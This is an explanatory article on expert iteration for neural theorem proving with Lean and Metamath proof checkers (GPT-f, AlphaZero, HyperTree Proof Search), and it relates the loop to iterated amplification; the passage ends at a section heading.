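# Expert iteration with formal proof checkers, and what it shows about iterated amplification

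## Proof checkers and the expert iteration loop

Since the 1950s, researchers have worked on automated theorem proving, the use of computer programs to find mathematical proofs. Around 2020 they added a new method, in which a language model proposes proofs and a program called a proof checker rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow from the rules of a fixed logic. The researchers then train the model on the remaining proofs and repeat the process. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, began this line of work at OpenAI with a system called GPT-f. By 2024 DeepMind's prover AlphaProof, together with a separate geometry program, had reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Yao (2026) recounts in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*.

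The training loop behind these systems is called expert iteration, and it comes from programs that play board games. Iterated amplification, an AI safety proposal for training AI on tasks that nobody can check directly, repeats much the same steps without a checker.

### A proof that a program can check

Mathematicians write proofs for one another and leave out whatever a competent reader can fill in, but a formal proof includes every detail. It is written in a language with an exact grammar, and each step applies a stated rule, an axiom or an earlier theorem. The two languages relevant here are Metamath and Lean. Metamath has only one kind of step, substitution into a known theorem. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created at Microsoft Research in 2013, also has powerful automated steps. Its volunteer-built library, mathlib, held over two million lines of formalized mathematics in 2025, by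 Yao's count.

Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the language's tutorial, begins with a theorem that needs no mathematics to follow: if p is true and q is true, then "p and q and p" is true. In Lean's notation the conclusion is p ∧ (q ∧ p), where the letters p and q stand for any two propositions and the sign ∧ means "and". The two assumptions have names: hp is the assumption that p holds, and hq the assumption that q holds. The chapter proves the theorem in five steps and then in two. A version in three shows the mechanism best:

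```
apply And.intro
exact hp
exact And.intro hq hp
```

A goal is a statement still to be proved, and the proof starts with one, p ∧ (q ∧ p). A tactic is a command that closes a goal or replaces it with other goals, called subgoals. The tactic `apply And.intro` uses the rule that "A and B" can be proved by proving A and B separately, so it replaces the original goal with two subgoals, p and q ∧ p. Then `exact hp` closes the goal p using hp, the assumption that p is true. The last line applies the "and" rule again, but this time supplies both proofs the rule needs, which closes q ∧ p and leaves no goals. If the second tactic had been `exact hq`, Lean would have reported an error, because hq proves q and the goal at that point is p.

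A finished proof is therefore a tree. The theorem is the root, each tactic adds a branch for every subgoal it creates, and a branch ends when a tactic leaves no subgoals.

### Why checking is cheap and finding is hard

That example hardly called for a decision, but Polu and Sutskever give one from Metamath that does, a proof that 3 + 2 = 5. A natural first step is to use the transitivity of equality, which says that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. The goal fixes A as 3 + 2 and C as 5, but B has to be chosen. The proof in Metamath's library uses 4 + 1. This leaves two subgoals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5, and the second is the definition of 5.

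B could have been any expression. Choosing 17 would make the subgoals false, and even a choice that makes them true, such as 2 + 3, may bring the proof no closer. Polu and Sutskever used a language model to propose terms like 4 + 1 because mechanical methods are very bad at this. Once 4 + 1 has been proposed, a checker only has to substitute it into the theorem and compare the result with the goal. A complete Metamath verifier is fast and takes a few hundred lines of code.

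The gap widens with length. Suppose a prover weighs eight tactics at every step and the proof it needs is ten steps long. There are more than a billion sequences of that length to try, and checking the right one takes ten steps. Some idea of the actual cost comes from Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, who carried GPT-f's method further in Lean. One of their proof searches expands up to 512 goals and samples eight tactics for each, so up to 4,096 tactics in all, and takes on average about six minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. (Lean proofs are not always quick to check, since one step can stand for a long calculation. The asymmetry is still enormous in most cases.)

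### What the kernel does and does not check

In Lean, tactics are instructions for building a proof. The proof itself is a proof term, an expression in Lean's core logic, and each tactic contributes to it. For the theorem above, Lean's *Tactics* prints the resulting term, a function that takes p, q, hp and hq and returns hp, hq and hp bundled together. The five-step and two-step versions build the same term.

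The part of Lean that checks this term is the kernel. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes it as a program with the minimum machinery needed to construct expressions of Lean's logic and check them. Everything else, including the tactics, is outside the kernel. A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. According to Lean's reference manual, a bug in a tactic does not threaten soundness, because the kernel must still check whatever the tactic produces. Yao traces this design to LCF, an early proof assistant from Stanford and later Edinburgh. The design suits machine learning very well because a neural network can propose tactics that are mostly nonsense and, in principle, do no harm beyond wasting time.

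The Lean manual's chapter on validating proofs distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem's statement means. The kernel checks only the former. If a person translates an olympiad problem into Lean and forgets a condition, the kernel will check proofs of the problem as written, and a model trained on those proofs gets credit for solving a different problem from the one intended.

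Axioms are another gap, because the kernel accepts any proof that follows from the axioms declared in the file and its imports. Lean treats `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, as an axiom, so a theorem that rests on an unfinished lemma can look complete until someone lists the axioms it depends on. Even the strictest procedure in the manual, which re-checks the proof where the code that produced it cannot interfere, relies on Lean's logic being sound and on the checking programs not all sharing a bug. Faults of several of these kinds have been found in practice.

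### Expert iteration in board games

Anthony, Tian and Barber named expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (May 2017) and tried it on the board game Hex. DeepMind arrived at the same scheme with AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, and Polu and colleagues credit DeepMind for it.

Anthony, Tian and Barber split the problem of playing well into planning and generalization. Tree search, the "expert", does the planning by slowly looking ahead from one position to find a good move. A neural network, the "apprentice", generalizes by learning to quickly predict the move the search would choose, including in positions that have never been searched. The network's predictions also guide the search, so as the network improves, the search finds better moves for it to learn from.

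Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the details for AlphaZero:

1. **Policy.** The network takes a board position s and returns a pair, (p, v) = f_θ(s), where θ stands for the network's parameters. The vector p assigns a probability to each move. The number v estimates how the game will end.
2. **Search.** From the current position the program plays out many simulated continuations. It favours moves that p rates as likely, that have led to high values of v, and that it has not yet tried often.
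3. **Improved targets.** The program counts how often the search took each move and turns the counts into new probabilities π. These are usually better than p, since they include the results of looking ahead. AlphaZero picks its moves from π for both sides, and at the end the rules of the game fix the outcome z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.
4. **Retraining.** Gradient descent adjusts θ to reduce the loss l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖². The first term pulls the estimate v towards the real outcome, the middle one pulls the quick guess p towards the search's choice π, and the last keeps the parameters small. The next games use the new network.

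AlphaZero started from random play and learned without human games. After four hours of training it was stronger than Stockfish, a world-champion chess program at the time, and the fully trained version played a 100-game match against Stockfish without losing a game. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, which gives some idea of how much a trained network narrows the search.

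The two main terms in that loss draw on different sources. π comes from the same network, run with additional search, while z comes from the rules of chess, which the network cannot change. z also affects π, because the search relies on v, which learns from z. So we cannot attribute AlphaZero's improvement to imitation of its own search alone, even though imitation is the most visible part of the loop.

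### The same loop with theorems

For theorem proving, the proof checker takes over the job of the rules of the game. Polu and colleagues start from a set S of formal statements, which need no proofs attached, and a base model θ₀ trained on human-written proofs from mathlib. Write θₖ for the model in round k. Then each round goes as follows:

1. For every statement in S, run one or more proof searches with θₖ.
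2. Keep the searches that end in a proof Lean accepts. Call this set Aₖ.
3. Build a training set Dₖ from the human proof steps plus the steps in all accepted proofs so far, A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₖ, with duplicates removed.
4. Fine-tune θ₀ on Dₖ. The result is θₖ₊₁.

Every round of training thus starts again from θ₀, with a growing set of proofs. The model also learns to judge how promising a goal is, and the search uses these judgements to choose which goal to expand next. The same network is therefore both the policy, which proposes tactics, and the critic, or value function, which rates goals.

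Lean can guarantee the critic's training label for a goal only when it accepts a proof of that goal. A goal that a search leaves open may be false or hard, or the search may just have used its steps elsewhere. Polu and colleagues label such goals as unprovable for training and acknowledge that some of the labels may be wrong. A proof search that fails outright also adds nothing to Dₖ, whereas a chess game always ends in a result that is informative for both sides.

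Polu and colleagues name two differences between board games and formal theorem proving that prevent AlphaZero's method from carrying over directly. The first is the infinite action space. A chess position allows a finite list of moves, but a tactic can contain any mathematical expression, such as the 4 + 1 above, an object that proves a "there exists" claim, or a whole new lemma. Since a network cannot assign a probability to each entry of an infinite list, it can instead generate tactics symbol by symbol, as a language model does, and the search then works with the few it has sampled.

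The other difference is that a prover has no opponent. In self-play the opponent is always as strong as the player, so the games stay winnable and automatically get harder as the player improves. A prover faces a fixed set of statements. If they are all too hard, it proves none of them, Aₖ stays empty, and the loop stops, since there is no obvious way to turn a statement it can't prove into an easier one worth practising on. Polu and colleagues conclude that the role of self-play is to supply a curriculum, and they replace it with large sets of statements of varied difficulty. Every later system also faces the problem of where to get its statements.

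### How researchers score a prover

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a system solves at least once in k attempts. If a model proves a given statement with probability r on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ, and pass@k is the average of this over all statements. A theorem that the model proves one time in twenty has about a 34% chance of being proved within 8 attempts and a 96% chance within 64. Before any expert iteration, Polu and colleagues' model scored 56.3% on held-out mathlib theorems at pass@1, 66.3% at pass@8 and 72.0% at pass@64.

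Such figures are only loosely comparable between systems, because an "attempt" can be a single sampled proof or a search through thousands of tactics. They also depend on having a checker. One correct proof among 64 is as useful as 64 correct proofs because Lean can identify it, whereas a set of 64 essays is much less useful to someone who can't tell which one is right.

The most common test set in the early work is miniF2F, which Zheng, Han and Polu published in 2021. It consists of 488 competition problems written in formal language, 244 for validation (tuning a system while building it) and 244 for final testing. The problems come from contests ranging from American high-school competitions to the International Mathematical Olympiad. Polu and colleagues prefer miniF2F to theorems held out from mathlib, partly because formal libraries contain so few problems of this type that a system cannot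 get far by recalling similar ones. The olympiad labels can overstate difficulty, since one of the two olympiad-derived problems their models solved, from 1961, is much weaker in its miniF2F form than in the original.

### The loop without a checker

Iterated amplification uses nearly the same loop. A trusted overseer, assisted by copies of the current model, works out better answers than the model gives alone. The model then learns to produce those answers directly, and copies of the improved model assist the overseer in the next round. The assisted overseer takes the place of the tree search, and its answers are the training target, like π in AlphaZero. Iterated amplification has no counterpart to z, and no kernel to reject bad answers before the model learns from them, because it is meant for tasks where no such test exists. The provers have improved a great deal, but with an exact test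 in every round, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the part of the loop they share with iterated amplification and how much comes from the checker.

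## GPT-f: training on accepted proofs in Metamath, then in Lean

The first version of GPT-f went through this loop only twice, and most of its ability came from training on human proofs and ordinary web text. OpenAI ran the loop for longer in 2022, after moving the system to Lean, and by the last round more than 90% of the model's training data came from its own proof searches. In both projects, the researchers also ran the system with part of the loop switched off. Those comparisons are some of the earliest evidence on which parts of expert iteration help a theorem prover.

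### Learning one step at a time

Polu and Sutskever trained GPT-f on Metamath's main library, which then held about 38,000 proofs. They split the proofs into about three million single steps, and held out roughly 1,000 theorems for validation and another 1,000 for a final test. Each training example consists of the word GOAL, a goal from some proof, the word PROOFSTEP, and the step the human author took at that point. The model learns to predict the text after PROOFSTEP. Polu and Sutskever call this the proofstep objective, and it is ordinary language modelling applied to proofs.

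Polu (2020), in *GPT-f paper*, a thread on the Lean community's chat, presented the system to Lean users. One of them, Jason Rute, wrote out the text for 3 + 2 = 5. In simplified notation it reads:

```
GOAL        3 + 2 = 5
PROOFSTEP   from A = B and C = B, conclude A = C
            A : 3 + 2
            B : 4 + 1
            C : 5
```

The model writes out the theorem's full statement instead of its name and fills in the variables, including the invented term 4 + 1. The second premise in this form of transitivity is reversed, C = B, so the second subgoal is 5 = 4 + 1, which is how the library defines 5.

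The other subgoal, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1, takes more work. The library's complete proof, Metamath Proof Explorer's *3p2e5* (2004), has eleven steps. Below, each line gives a goal and the rule that deals with it, with any subgoals indented underneath:

```
3 + 2 = 5                              transitivity, B is 4 + 1
   3 + 2 = 4 + 1                       transitivity, B is (3 + 1) + 1
      3 + 2 = (3 + 1) + 1              transitivity, B is 3 + (1 + 1)
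         3 + 2 = 3 + (1 + 1)           add equals to 3
            2 = 1 + 1                  definition of 2
         (3 + 1) + 1 = 3 + (1 + 1)     associativity of addition
            3 is a complex number      earlier theorem
            1 is a complex number      axiom
      4 + 1 = (3 + 1) + 1              add 1 to equals
         4 = 3 + 1                     definition of 4
   5 = 4 + 1                           definition of 5
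```

Transitivity is used three times, and each use requires coming up with a middle term. In the other eight steps, the goal determines every substitution, and the only choice is which theorem to use. Metamath proofs are long because they spell out every step at this level of detail. Polu and Sutskever wrote a program that generates arithmetic proofs as extra training data, and its proofs about dividing nine-digit numbers average 93 steps.

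### Searching by the model's own confidence

GPT-f builds a proof by searching through single steps proposed by a model. The search keeps a list of open goals, which at first contains only the theorem. It takes the most promising goal, samples 32 tactics for it from the model, and passes them to a Metamath checker. Tactics that pass add their subgoals to the list, and the search repeats this expansion with the next goal. Each attempt allows 128 expansions. In its standard evaluation, GPT-f makes four attempts at each theorem, each from scratch, so it can try up to 16,384 tactics per theorem.

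As Polu explained to the Lean users, the checker rejects a step if the model has written down a theorem that isn't in the library. A proof may only use theorems that come before its own in the library, since a later one might depend on the very result in question. (Polu put the benefit of dropping that restriction at two or three percentage points.)

In the first version, the most promising goal is the one with the highest cumulative log-probability, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each tactic on the way from the theorem to that goal. Ranking by this sum is the same as ranking by the product of the probabilities. If the model gave the first tactic a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.2, the resulting goal has a score of log 0.1. Each further tactic multiplies the product by another number below one, so the search tends to try many shallow goals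 before it follows any line very far. The score also doesn't measure whether a goal can be proved, and a tactic with a high probability can still lead to an unprovable goal.

### Learning from goals that stayed open

Polu and Sutskever therefore trained the same model on a second kind of text, the word GOAL, a goal, the word OUTCOME, and a single letter, P if a proof search had closed the goal and N if it hadn't. To score a new goal g, the search reads off the probability the model gives to the letter P; call it f(g). A tactic is only useful if all the subgoals it creates have proofs, so the value of a goal is the product of f over that goal and its siblings:

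V(g) = ∏ f(g′), with g′ running over all the subgoals from the same tactic.

Suppose a tactic leaves two subgoals, which the model scores at 0.9 and 0.5. Both get the product, 0.45, as their value, and the search will expand them together or leave both for later.

The labels come from GPT-f's own searches. In the first round it searches for proofs of the training theorems with the log-probability score, and the researchers collect every goal it visited along with its outcome. They add the new proofs to the human ones, retrain the model on both kinds of text, and run the next round with V choosing the goals. To see what V contributed, they also trained models on the new proofs alone, with no value function. The share of validation theorems that each version proved was as follows:

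| Model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters, policy only | 34.79% | 38.17% | 38.34% |
| 160 million parameters, policy and value | 34.79% | 39.27% | 40.70% |
| 700 million parameters, policy only | 42.56% | 42.23% | 43.15% |
| 700 million parameters, policy and value | 42.56% | 44.59% | 47.21% |

Two rounds of training on its own accepted proofs let the larger model prove only about six more theorems per thousand, whereas adding the value function raised the gain to nearly fifty. The new proofs probably taught the model little because it already had a human proof of every theorem it was practising on. The library contains no failed attempts, and only the value function learned from such attempts. The policy-only version is the closest thing here to plain imitation of a search, so its small gain is a reason not to credit imitation with the whole improvement.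 This is only one experiment, though, with two rounds and theorems that people had already proved.

Polu and Sutskever also found that overfitting, where a model fits its training data so closely that it does worse on other data, was very damaging in the iterative process. In ordinary training, a little overfitting was harmless and often helped. They suggest that an overfitted model is overconfident in its predictions on the training theorems, so its searches stop exploring and produce little new data for the next round. They therefore stopped training when the loss on held-out data reached its minimum.

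They stopped at two rounds because of the computing time required. Each search for proofs of the whole training set took about 20,000 V100 GPU-hours, while training the model took only 500 to 1,000, by Polu's estimate.

### Where the 56% came from

For the final test, the researchers doubled the number of expansions to 256 and raised the number of attempts from four to 32. GPT-f proved 56.22% of the test theorems. The best earlier system for Metamath, MetaGen-IL, had proved 21.16%.

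Expert iteration accounts for a fairly small part of that difference. On the validation set, a small GPT-f model without any pre-training scored 28.96%, and a larger one scored 31.58%. Pre-training the larger model on web text and then on mathematics papers, code and a mathematics question site added 11 points, the largest single gain. The two rounds with the value function added under five points, and the extra search at test time added about nine. MetaGen-IL also had only about 300,000 parameters, so the difference between the two scores reflects a much bigger model and much more computation as well as a better method.

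Christian Szegedy, whose group worked on a prover for another system, HOL Light, raised the cost objection in the same chat thread. His group's prover reached 70% on HOL Light's library, or 67% without imitating any existing proofs, using a few minutes of ordinary processor time per attempt. The group had also tried a generative model like GPT-f, but got comparable results and couldn't justify the expense. The 70% isn't directly comparable with GPT-f's 56% because the two libraries differ, but it shows that in 2020 a language model wasn't obviously the best way to prove library theorems.

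### Shorter proofs for the library

When the researchers tested GPT-f on held-out theorems, giving it only the statements, some of its proofs were shorter than the human ones. Polu (2020), in *Deep Learning powered proof shortening*, offered a batch of the shorter proofs to the Metamath community in March, six months before the GPT-f paper appeared. Alexander van der Vekens, who had written several of the originals, looked closely at four. The biggest reduction was from 33 essential steps to 16, and in each case most of the saving came from using one library theorem that the original had not. Polu and Sutskever eventually contributed 23 shortened proofs. As far as they could establish, this made GPT-f the first deep learning system to add to a formal library.

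The Metamath community wanted more than valid proofs. One member, Benoit, immediately asked whether any of the new proofs relied on additional axioms, because Metamath's users will often keep a longer proof if it assumes less. Some library statements also carry the note "New usage is discouraged". A later thread, *More proof shortenings from OpenAI's models*, gives the example of the definition of the number 1, which could change if the library built the complex numbers differently, so proofs that use it directly are unwelcome even when they are correct. Metamath's checker enforces neither condition, so people had to add them.

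Benoit then cut one of the shortened proofs from 67 bytes to 45 by hand. He also suggested two long geometry theorems as a test, but the prover failed to prove either one after a weekend of searching.

### The move to Lean

By 2022 OpenAI had switched to Lean, where proofs are typically ten times shorter than in Metamath. A single Lean tactic can do a long division, so the model no longer has to get 93 steps right in a row. But it has to learn to use tactics that are themselves small search programs.

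Polu and colleagues kept the proofstep objective and replaced the P-or-N question with a finer one, the proofsize objective. The model now predicts how many tactics the proof of a goal will need. Its answer is one of eleven buckets: bucket 10 is for the shortest proofs, bucket 1 for proofs of more than 20 steps, and bucket 0 for goals that no search has closed. If p_b is the probability the model gives to bucket b, the value of a goal is

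v(g) = (1/10) · Σ b · p_b(g), summed over b = 0, …, 10.

A goal gets a value of 1 if the model puts all its probability on a very short proof, 0 if it puts all of it on no proof being found, and 0.5 if it splits it evenly between the two. The new objective steers the search towards short proofs, but the measured benefit was small. The model proved 56.3% of validation theorems at the first attempt, compared with 55.6% using the old P-or-N labels.

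The researchers first ran one search for each of about 25,000 theorems in the training part of mathlib and trained the base model on the results. This raised the score on mathlib's validation theorems from 46.7% to 56.3%. At first, what the model learned from these searches hardly helped with the competition problems of miniF2F, a different kind of mathematics, where the score went from 28.4% to 28.5%.

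### Eight more rounds

They then ran eight rounds of the loop on the same mathlib theorems. Pass@1 on the validation theorems rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. The improvement was logarithmic in the number of rounds, so each doubling of the rounds added about the same amount. This time the score on the validation half of miniF2F rose too, from 28.5% to 31.3%, although the training problems still contained no competition mathematics.

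Polu and colleagues found that removing duplicates across all rounds was important to keep the process stable. An easy theorem gets a new proof in every round, so without deduplication its steps would presumably crowd out everything else. Deduplication merges all the searches for a theorem into one growing tree, which contains every accepted proof so far and every goal that remains open. If a goal has proofs of different lengths, the shortest one determines its label.

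Because every round starts again from the base model, a bad round can affect later ones only through the data it leaves behind. It also means that a model may fail on a theorem that an earlier model proved. In a discussion of the release, Polu said that some hard theorems were proved only once in the whole process, although the latest model could usually find a proof again if it had enough attempts. (The developers of HyperTree Proof Search later compared separate rounds like these with continuous training.)

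Between the first round and the last, the number of training theorems with a machine-found proof rose from 17,390 to 19,476, and the average length of those proofs fell from 4.8 steps to 4.0. Polu and colleagues suggest that the model improves both because it finds original proofs of theorems it could already prove and because it proves a few slightly harder ones each round. Mathlib has human proofs of all these theorems, so this experiment can't separate the two effects.

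### Is training better than simply trying again?

Repeated rounds of expert iteration take a lot of computation, which could instead be used for more attempts with the same model. Polu and colleagues compared the two approaches. They retrained one system after every round and kept sampling from the original model in the other. Each system made 16 attempts per round at each validation theorem, and the researchers tracked the cumulative number proved. The retrained system proved more theorems, and its success rate rose faster as the rounds went on.

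A fair comparison also has to count the compute the first system used for retraining and for its searches on the training theorems. The researchers estimated how the second system would have done with that much more compute by fitting a curve to its results and shifting the curve, rather than by running the system for longer. Expert iteration still came out clearly ahead, but the comparison at equal compute relies on this extrapolation.

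The advantage also shrinks when both models get many attempts. After eight rounds, the model leads the starting model by 6.3 points at one attempt, 4.4 at eight and 3.8 at 64. With eight attempts, the starting model proves 66.3% of the theorems, more than the final model does with one. So a good part of the gain comes from proving theorems in fewer attempts that the starting model would have proved eventually. That is still useful when a search takes six minutes, but it leaves open whether training on accepted proofs can let a model prove theorems that it would practically never prove with repeated attempts.

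### Inequalities with a known difficulty

To find out, the researchers needed problems whose difficulty they could set in advance, so they wrote a program that makes inequalities. It starts from standard results such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, or the fact that a square is never negative. An easy example from its output is

2a(a − 68) ≤ (a − 68)² + a²,

which is true because the right side minus the left is 68². The program makes harder problems by combining inequalities, for instance by adding or multiplying them. The number of combinations, from zero to six, is the main measure of difficulty. A second setting makes the expressions themselves more complicated.

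The researchers generated 5,600 statements, 800 at each of the seven levels, and gave the model no proofs of them. They gave it proofs of 100 separate level-one statements to show it what such problems look like. Then they ran the loop on the 5,600 statements together with mathlib, with one search per statement per round. The model tried every statement in every round, and nobody sorted them by difficulty. It proved the easy ones, trained on those proofs, and in later rounds proved some that had been too hard before.

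At level six, expert iteration found six proofs, while the system that only sampled found none. Six out of 800 is a low rate, and these inequalities are artificial, with a regular structure that a model can pick up from simpler cases. Even so, this is the clearest evidence in the two papers that the loop can solve problems beyond its starting point, and the accepted proofs can't have repeated human data at that level. Lean's checking was enough to replace the missing solutions, provided that the set contained problems at every level in between.

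### A hand-made set of problems

The researchers then applied the same idea to miniF2F. They had 327 exercises translated into Lean by hand, 302 from two textbooks for competition students and 25 from a collection of competition problems called MATH. Again they supplied statements without proofs. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes such statements, chosen by people, as a substitute for self-play. Writing a statement is much less work than writing its proof, but it is still slow, and DeepMind later automated it for AlphaProof.

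The new loop combined mathlib, the inequalities and the 327 exercises, with eight searches per round for each exercise. By the end it had proved 100 of them. Polu and colleagues took the low number as a sign that the set had too few problems of intermediate difficulty. The scores below compare the starting model with the two trained versions:

| Model | mathlib validation, pass@1 | miniF2F validation, pass@1 | miniF2F validation, pass@64 | miniF2F test, pass@1 | miniF2F test, pass@64 |
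|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.3% | 28.5% | 41.2% | 25.9% | 33.6% |
| Eight rounds on mathlib | 62.6% | 31.3% | 44.1% | 27.2% | 35.2% |
| Eight rounds on all three sets | 61.7% | 33.6% | 47.3% | 29.6% | 36.6% |

The added problems improved performance on competition mathematics but lowered it on mathlib by slightly under a point. They also raised the number of searches per round from about 25,000 to 33,000. As a control, the researchers ran the mathlib loop with two searches per theorem, about 50,000 a round, and they still credit the new problems with the improvement on competition mathematics.

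On the test half of miniF2F, the gains are modest. With 64 attempts per problem, the whole process adds three percentage points, or about seven of the 244 problems. OpenAI announced a new record of 41.2%, up from 29.3%, but those figures are for the validation half with eight attempts per problem. The corresponding figures for the test half are 34.5% and 29.2%.

One of the 327 exercises also contained a mistake. It defines two functions, f(x) = ax + b and g(x) = bx + a, where a and b are different numbers, and asks for a proof that a + b = 0 under a further condition. Bailey (2022), in *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, noticed on the day of the release that the Lean version had f in both places, so it assumes that f(x) equals both ax + b and bx + a. Setting x = 0 gives a = b, which contradicts the assumption that they differ, and anything follows from a contradiction. The model's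 proof sets x to 0. Polu and colleagues had presented it as an example of several non-trivial steps in a row. Polu agreed that the typo made the problem trivial, and added that student contractors had translated the statements and that this wasn't the first such error.

### What the model does and what Lean does

One of the two olympiad-derived problems that the trained models solved dates from 1964. It asks for a proof that if a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, then

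a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc.

The one-line proof calls `nlinarith`, a Lean tactic that tries to derive an inequality from known facts, and supplies the fact that squares such as (b − a)² and (c − b)² are never negative. Lean then does the long algebra. The squares appear nowhere in the problem, and the tactic fails without them. Choosing them is the same kind of invention as choosing 4 + 1 in Metamath.

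This division of labour makes some scores hard to interpret as measures of reasoning. In one MiniF2F problem, the task is to add up the final digits of all the multiples of 3 between 0 and 50. The formal version states the answer, 78, and a single command proves it by making Lean compute both sides. Polu and colleagues say that many problems designed to be laborious for people become trivial this way.

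Polu and colleagues saw the main limitation as their models' inability to chain together more than two or three non-trivial steps except in rare cases, so the models solved hard olympiad problems only occasionally. Larger models did better on a single attempt, but for the same computation, more attempts with a smaller model often gave a better final result. Training the last model had already taken about 2,000 A100-days. The models could propose intermediate lemmas, which can make a long proof much shorter, but most were shallow and took only a few steps to prove. Polu and colleagues recommended work on search procedures that make better use of these lemmas.

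## HyperTree Proof Search: searching over all subgoals at once

GPT-f expands whichever open goal looks best, so it can jump between half-finished proofs without completing any of them. In *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), most of them at Meta AI, replaced this with a search that works on a whole candidate proof at a time. They adapted it from AlphaZero's search and used it to train a prover called Evariste. They also compared several ways of turning a finished search into training data, and the choice made a large difference.

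### Every subgoal needs a proof

"HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving" gives the example of a theorem that if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k, for natural numbers. The tactic `induction k` replaces this goal with two subgoals. The first is n + 0 ≤ m + 0, which is just the assumption. The second is that if the inequality holds for k, then it holds for k + 1, and proving it takes two more tactics. A prover must prove both subgoals to prove the theorem, but it needs only one tactic that works for each goal.

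Proof search can be treated as a two-player game. The prover chooses a tactic, an opponent chooses which of the resulting subgoals the prover must face, and the theorem has a proof if the prover can win whatever the opponent chooses. Holophrasm, an earlier prover for Metamath, worked roughly like this. Lample and colleagues argue that AlphaZero's search is a poor fit because it follows one line of play at a time and concentrates on the opponent's most likely replies. In a proof, a neglected reply may be a subgoal that looks easy but is impossible to prove, in which case any work on the other subgoals is wasted.

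Bad moves also do more harm in theorem proving than in chess. A weak chess move rarely loses the game at once, so exploring it still gives the search useful information. A bad tactic often leaves a false subgoal, and the search can use much of its budget trying to prove it. If every tactic the model samples for a goal fails, the search has no indication of where to look next.

Fortunately most tactics leave only one or two subgoals, so a search can afford to follow all of them together.

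### Selection, expansion and back-propagation

HyperTree Proof Search, or HTPS, stores what it has explored as a hypergraph, a graph in which each edge leads from one node to a set of nodes. The nodes are goals and the edges are tactics. A tactic that closes its goal leads to the empty set. A proof is a hypertree (a hypergraph without cycles) that starts at the theorem and in which every branch ends in an empty set.

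For each goal g and tactic t, the search records N(g, t), the number of times it has selected t at g, and W(g, t), the total value from those selections. The average value is Q(g, t) = W(g, t) / N(g, t). The search then repeats three steps until it finds a proof or runs out of budget.

**Selection** starts at the theorem and picks the tactic with the highest value of

Q(g, t) + c · P(t | g) · √(Σ N(g, ·)) / (1 + N(g, t)).

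This rule is PUCT, for "predictor upper confidence bound applied to trees", and AlphaZero uses it too. P(t | g) is the probability that the policy gives to the tactic, the sum counts all the visits to g so far, and c sets how much exploration to do. At first the policy's opinion dominates. As the visits to a tactic add up, the second term shrinks and the measured average Q takes over. (In practice the counts also include selections still in progress, so that several selections made before the model responds don't all choose the same tactics.)

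If the chosen tactic leaves two subgoals, the search picks a tactic for each, and so on down every branch. It ends up with a partial proof in which some goals are solved, and solving the rest would complete it.

**Expansion** samples new tactics for each open goal and runs them in the proof assistant. A goal counts as solved if some tactic closes it or leaves only solved subgoals. It counts as invalid if every sampled tactic fails or leads to an invalid goal, and the search drops tactics that lead to invalid goals. A provable goal can therefore count as invalid if the search doesn't sample the right tactics. In Lean, the search calls the kernel after every tactic.

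**Back-propagation** gives each leaf of the partial proof a value v: 1 if it is solved, 0 if it is invalid, and otherwise the critic's estimate of the chance of proving it. The value of any other goal is the product of the values of its subgoals:

v(g) = ∏ v(g′), with g′ running over the subgoals of the chosen tactic.

In the paper's example, the theorem g has two subgoals, g₀ and g₁. The first has two subgoals of its own, of which the search has just solved one. The critic rates the other at 0.1 and the only subgoal of g₁ at 0.4:

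```
g                     0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04
   g0                 1 × 0.1 = 0.1
      g2  solved      1
      g3  open        0.1
   g1                 0.4
      g4  open        0.4
```

The search had tried this tactic at g once before, with a value of 0.5. So W rises from 0.5 to 0.54, N rises from 1 to 2, and the average Q falls to 0.27. Another tactic at g has an average of 0.3, so the search will probably select a different tactic next, even though only one of this tactic's subgoals, g₃, looked unpromising.

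### What the product assumes

Multiplying the values gives the probability that all the subgoals are provable only if the subgoals are independent, which Lample and colleagues assume for simplicity. If two subgoals depend on the same missing lemma and each has a 50% chance of being provable, then either both can be proved or neither can. The chance that both are provable is therefore 50%, but the product is 25%. As a result, the rule undervalues tactics that split a goal into closely related pieces.

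Lean has a stronger kind of dependence between subgoals. A prover can apply the transitivity of equality to 3 + 2 = 5 without choosing the middle term, which leaves the subgoals 3 + 2 = B and B = 5. Here B is a metavariable, a placeholder to be filled in later. Setting B to 3 + 2 proves the first subgoal but turns the second back into the original problem. HTPS splits subgoals only when they share no metavariable, and treats them as a single goal otherwise.

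*Nazrin* (2026), which presents a neural proof tactic for Lean, credits HTPS with pioneering the product rule, though GPT-f had already multiplied the scores of sibling goals. HTPS extended the multiplication to a whole partial proof. Several later systems rate a tactic by its hardest subgoal. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover from the company Harmonic that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The prover chooses the most promising tactic and then works on its hardest subgoal first. *REAP* (2026), by Wang, Ren and colleagues, presents an open search framework for Lean that uses the minimum value among a tactic's unsolved subgoals. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026), which applies tree search to the analysis of security protocols, does the same. These designs are close to the two-player game, with an opponent who looks for the hardest subgoal instead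 of a likely one. Taking the minimum doesn't require the subgoals to be independent, but it gives a tactic with one hard subgoal the same value as a tactic with five equally hard ones.

### Training without rounds

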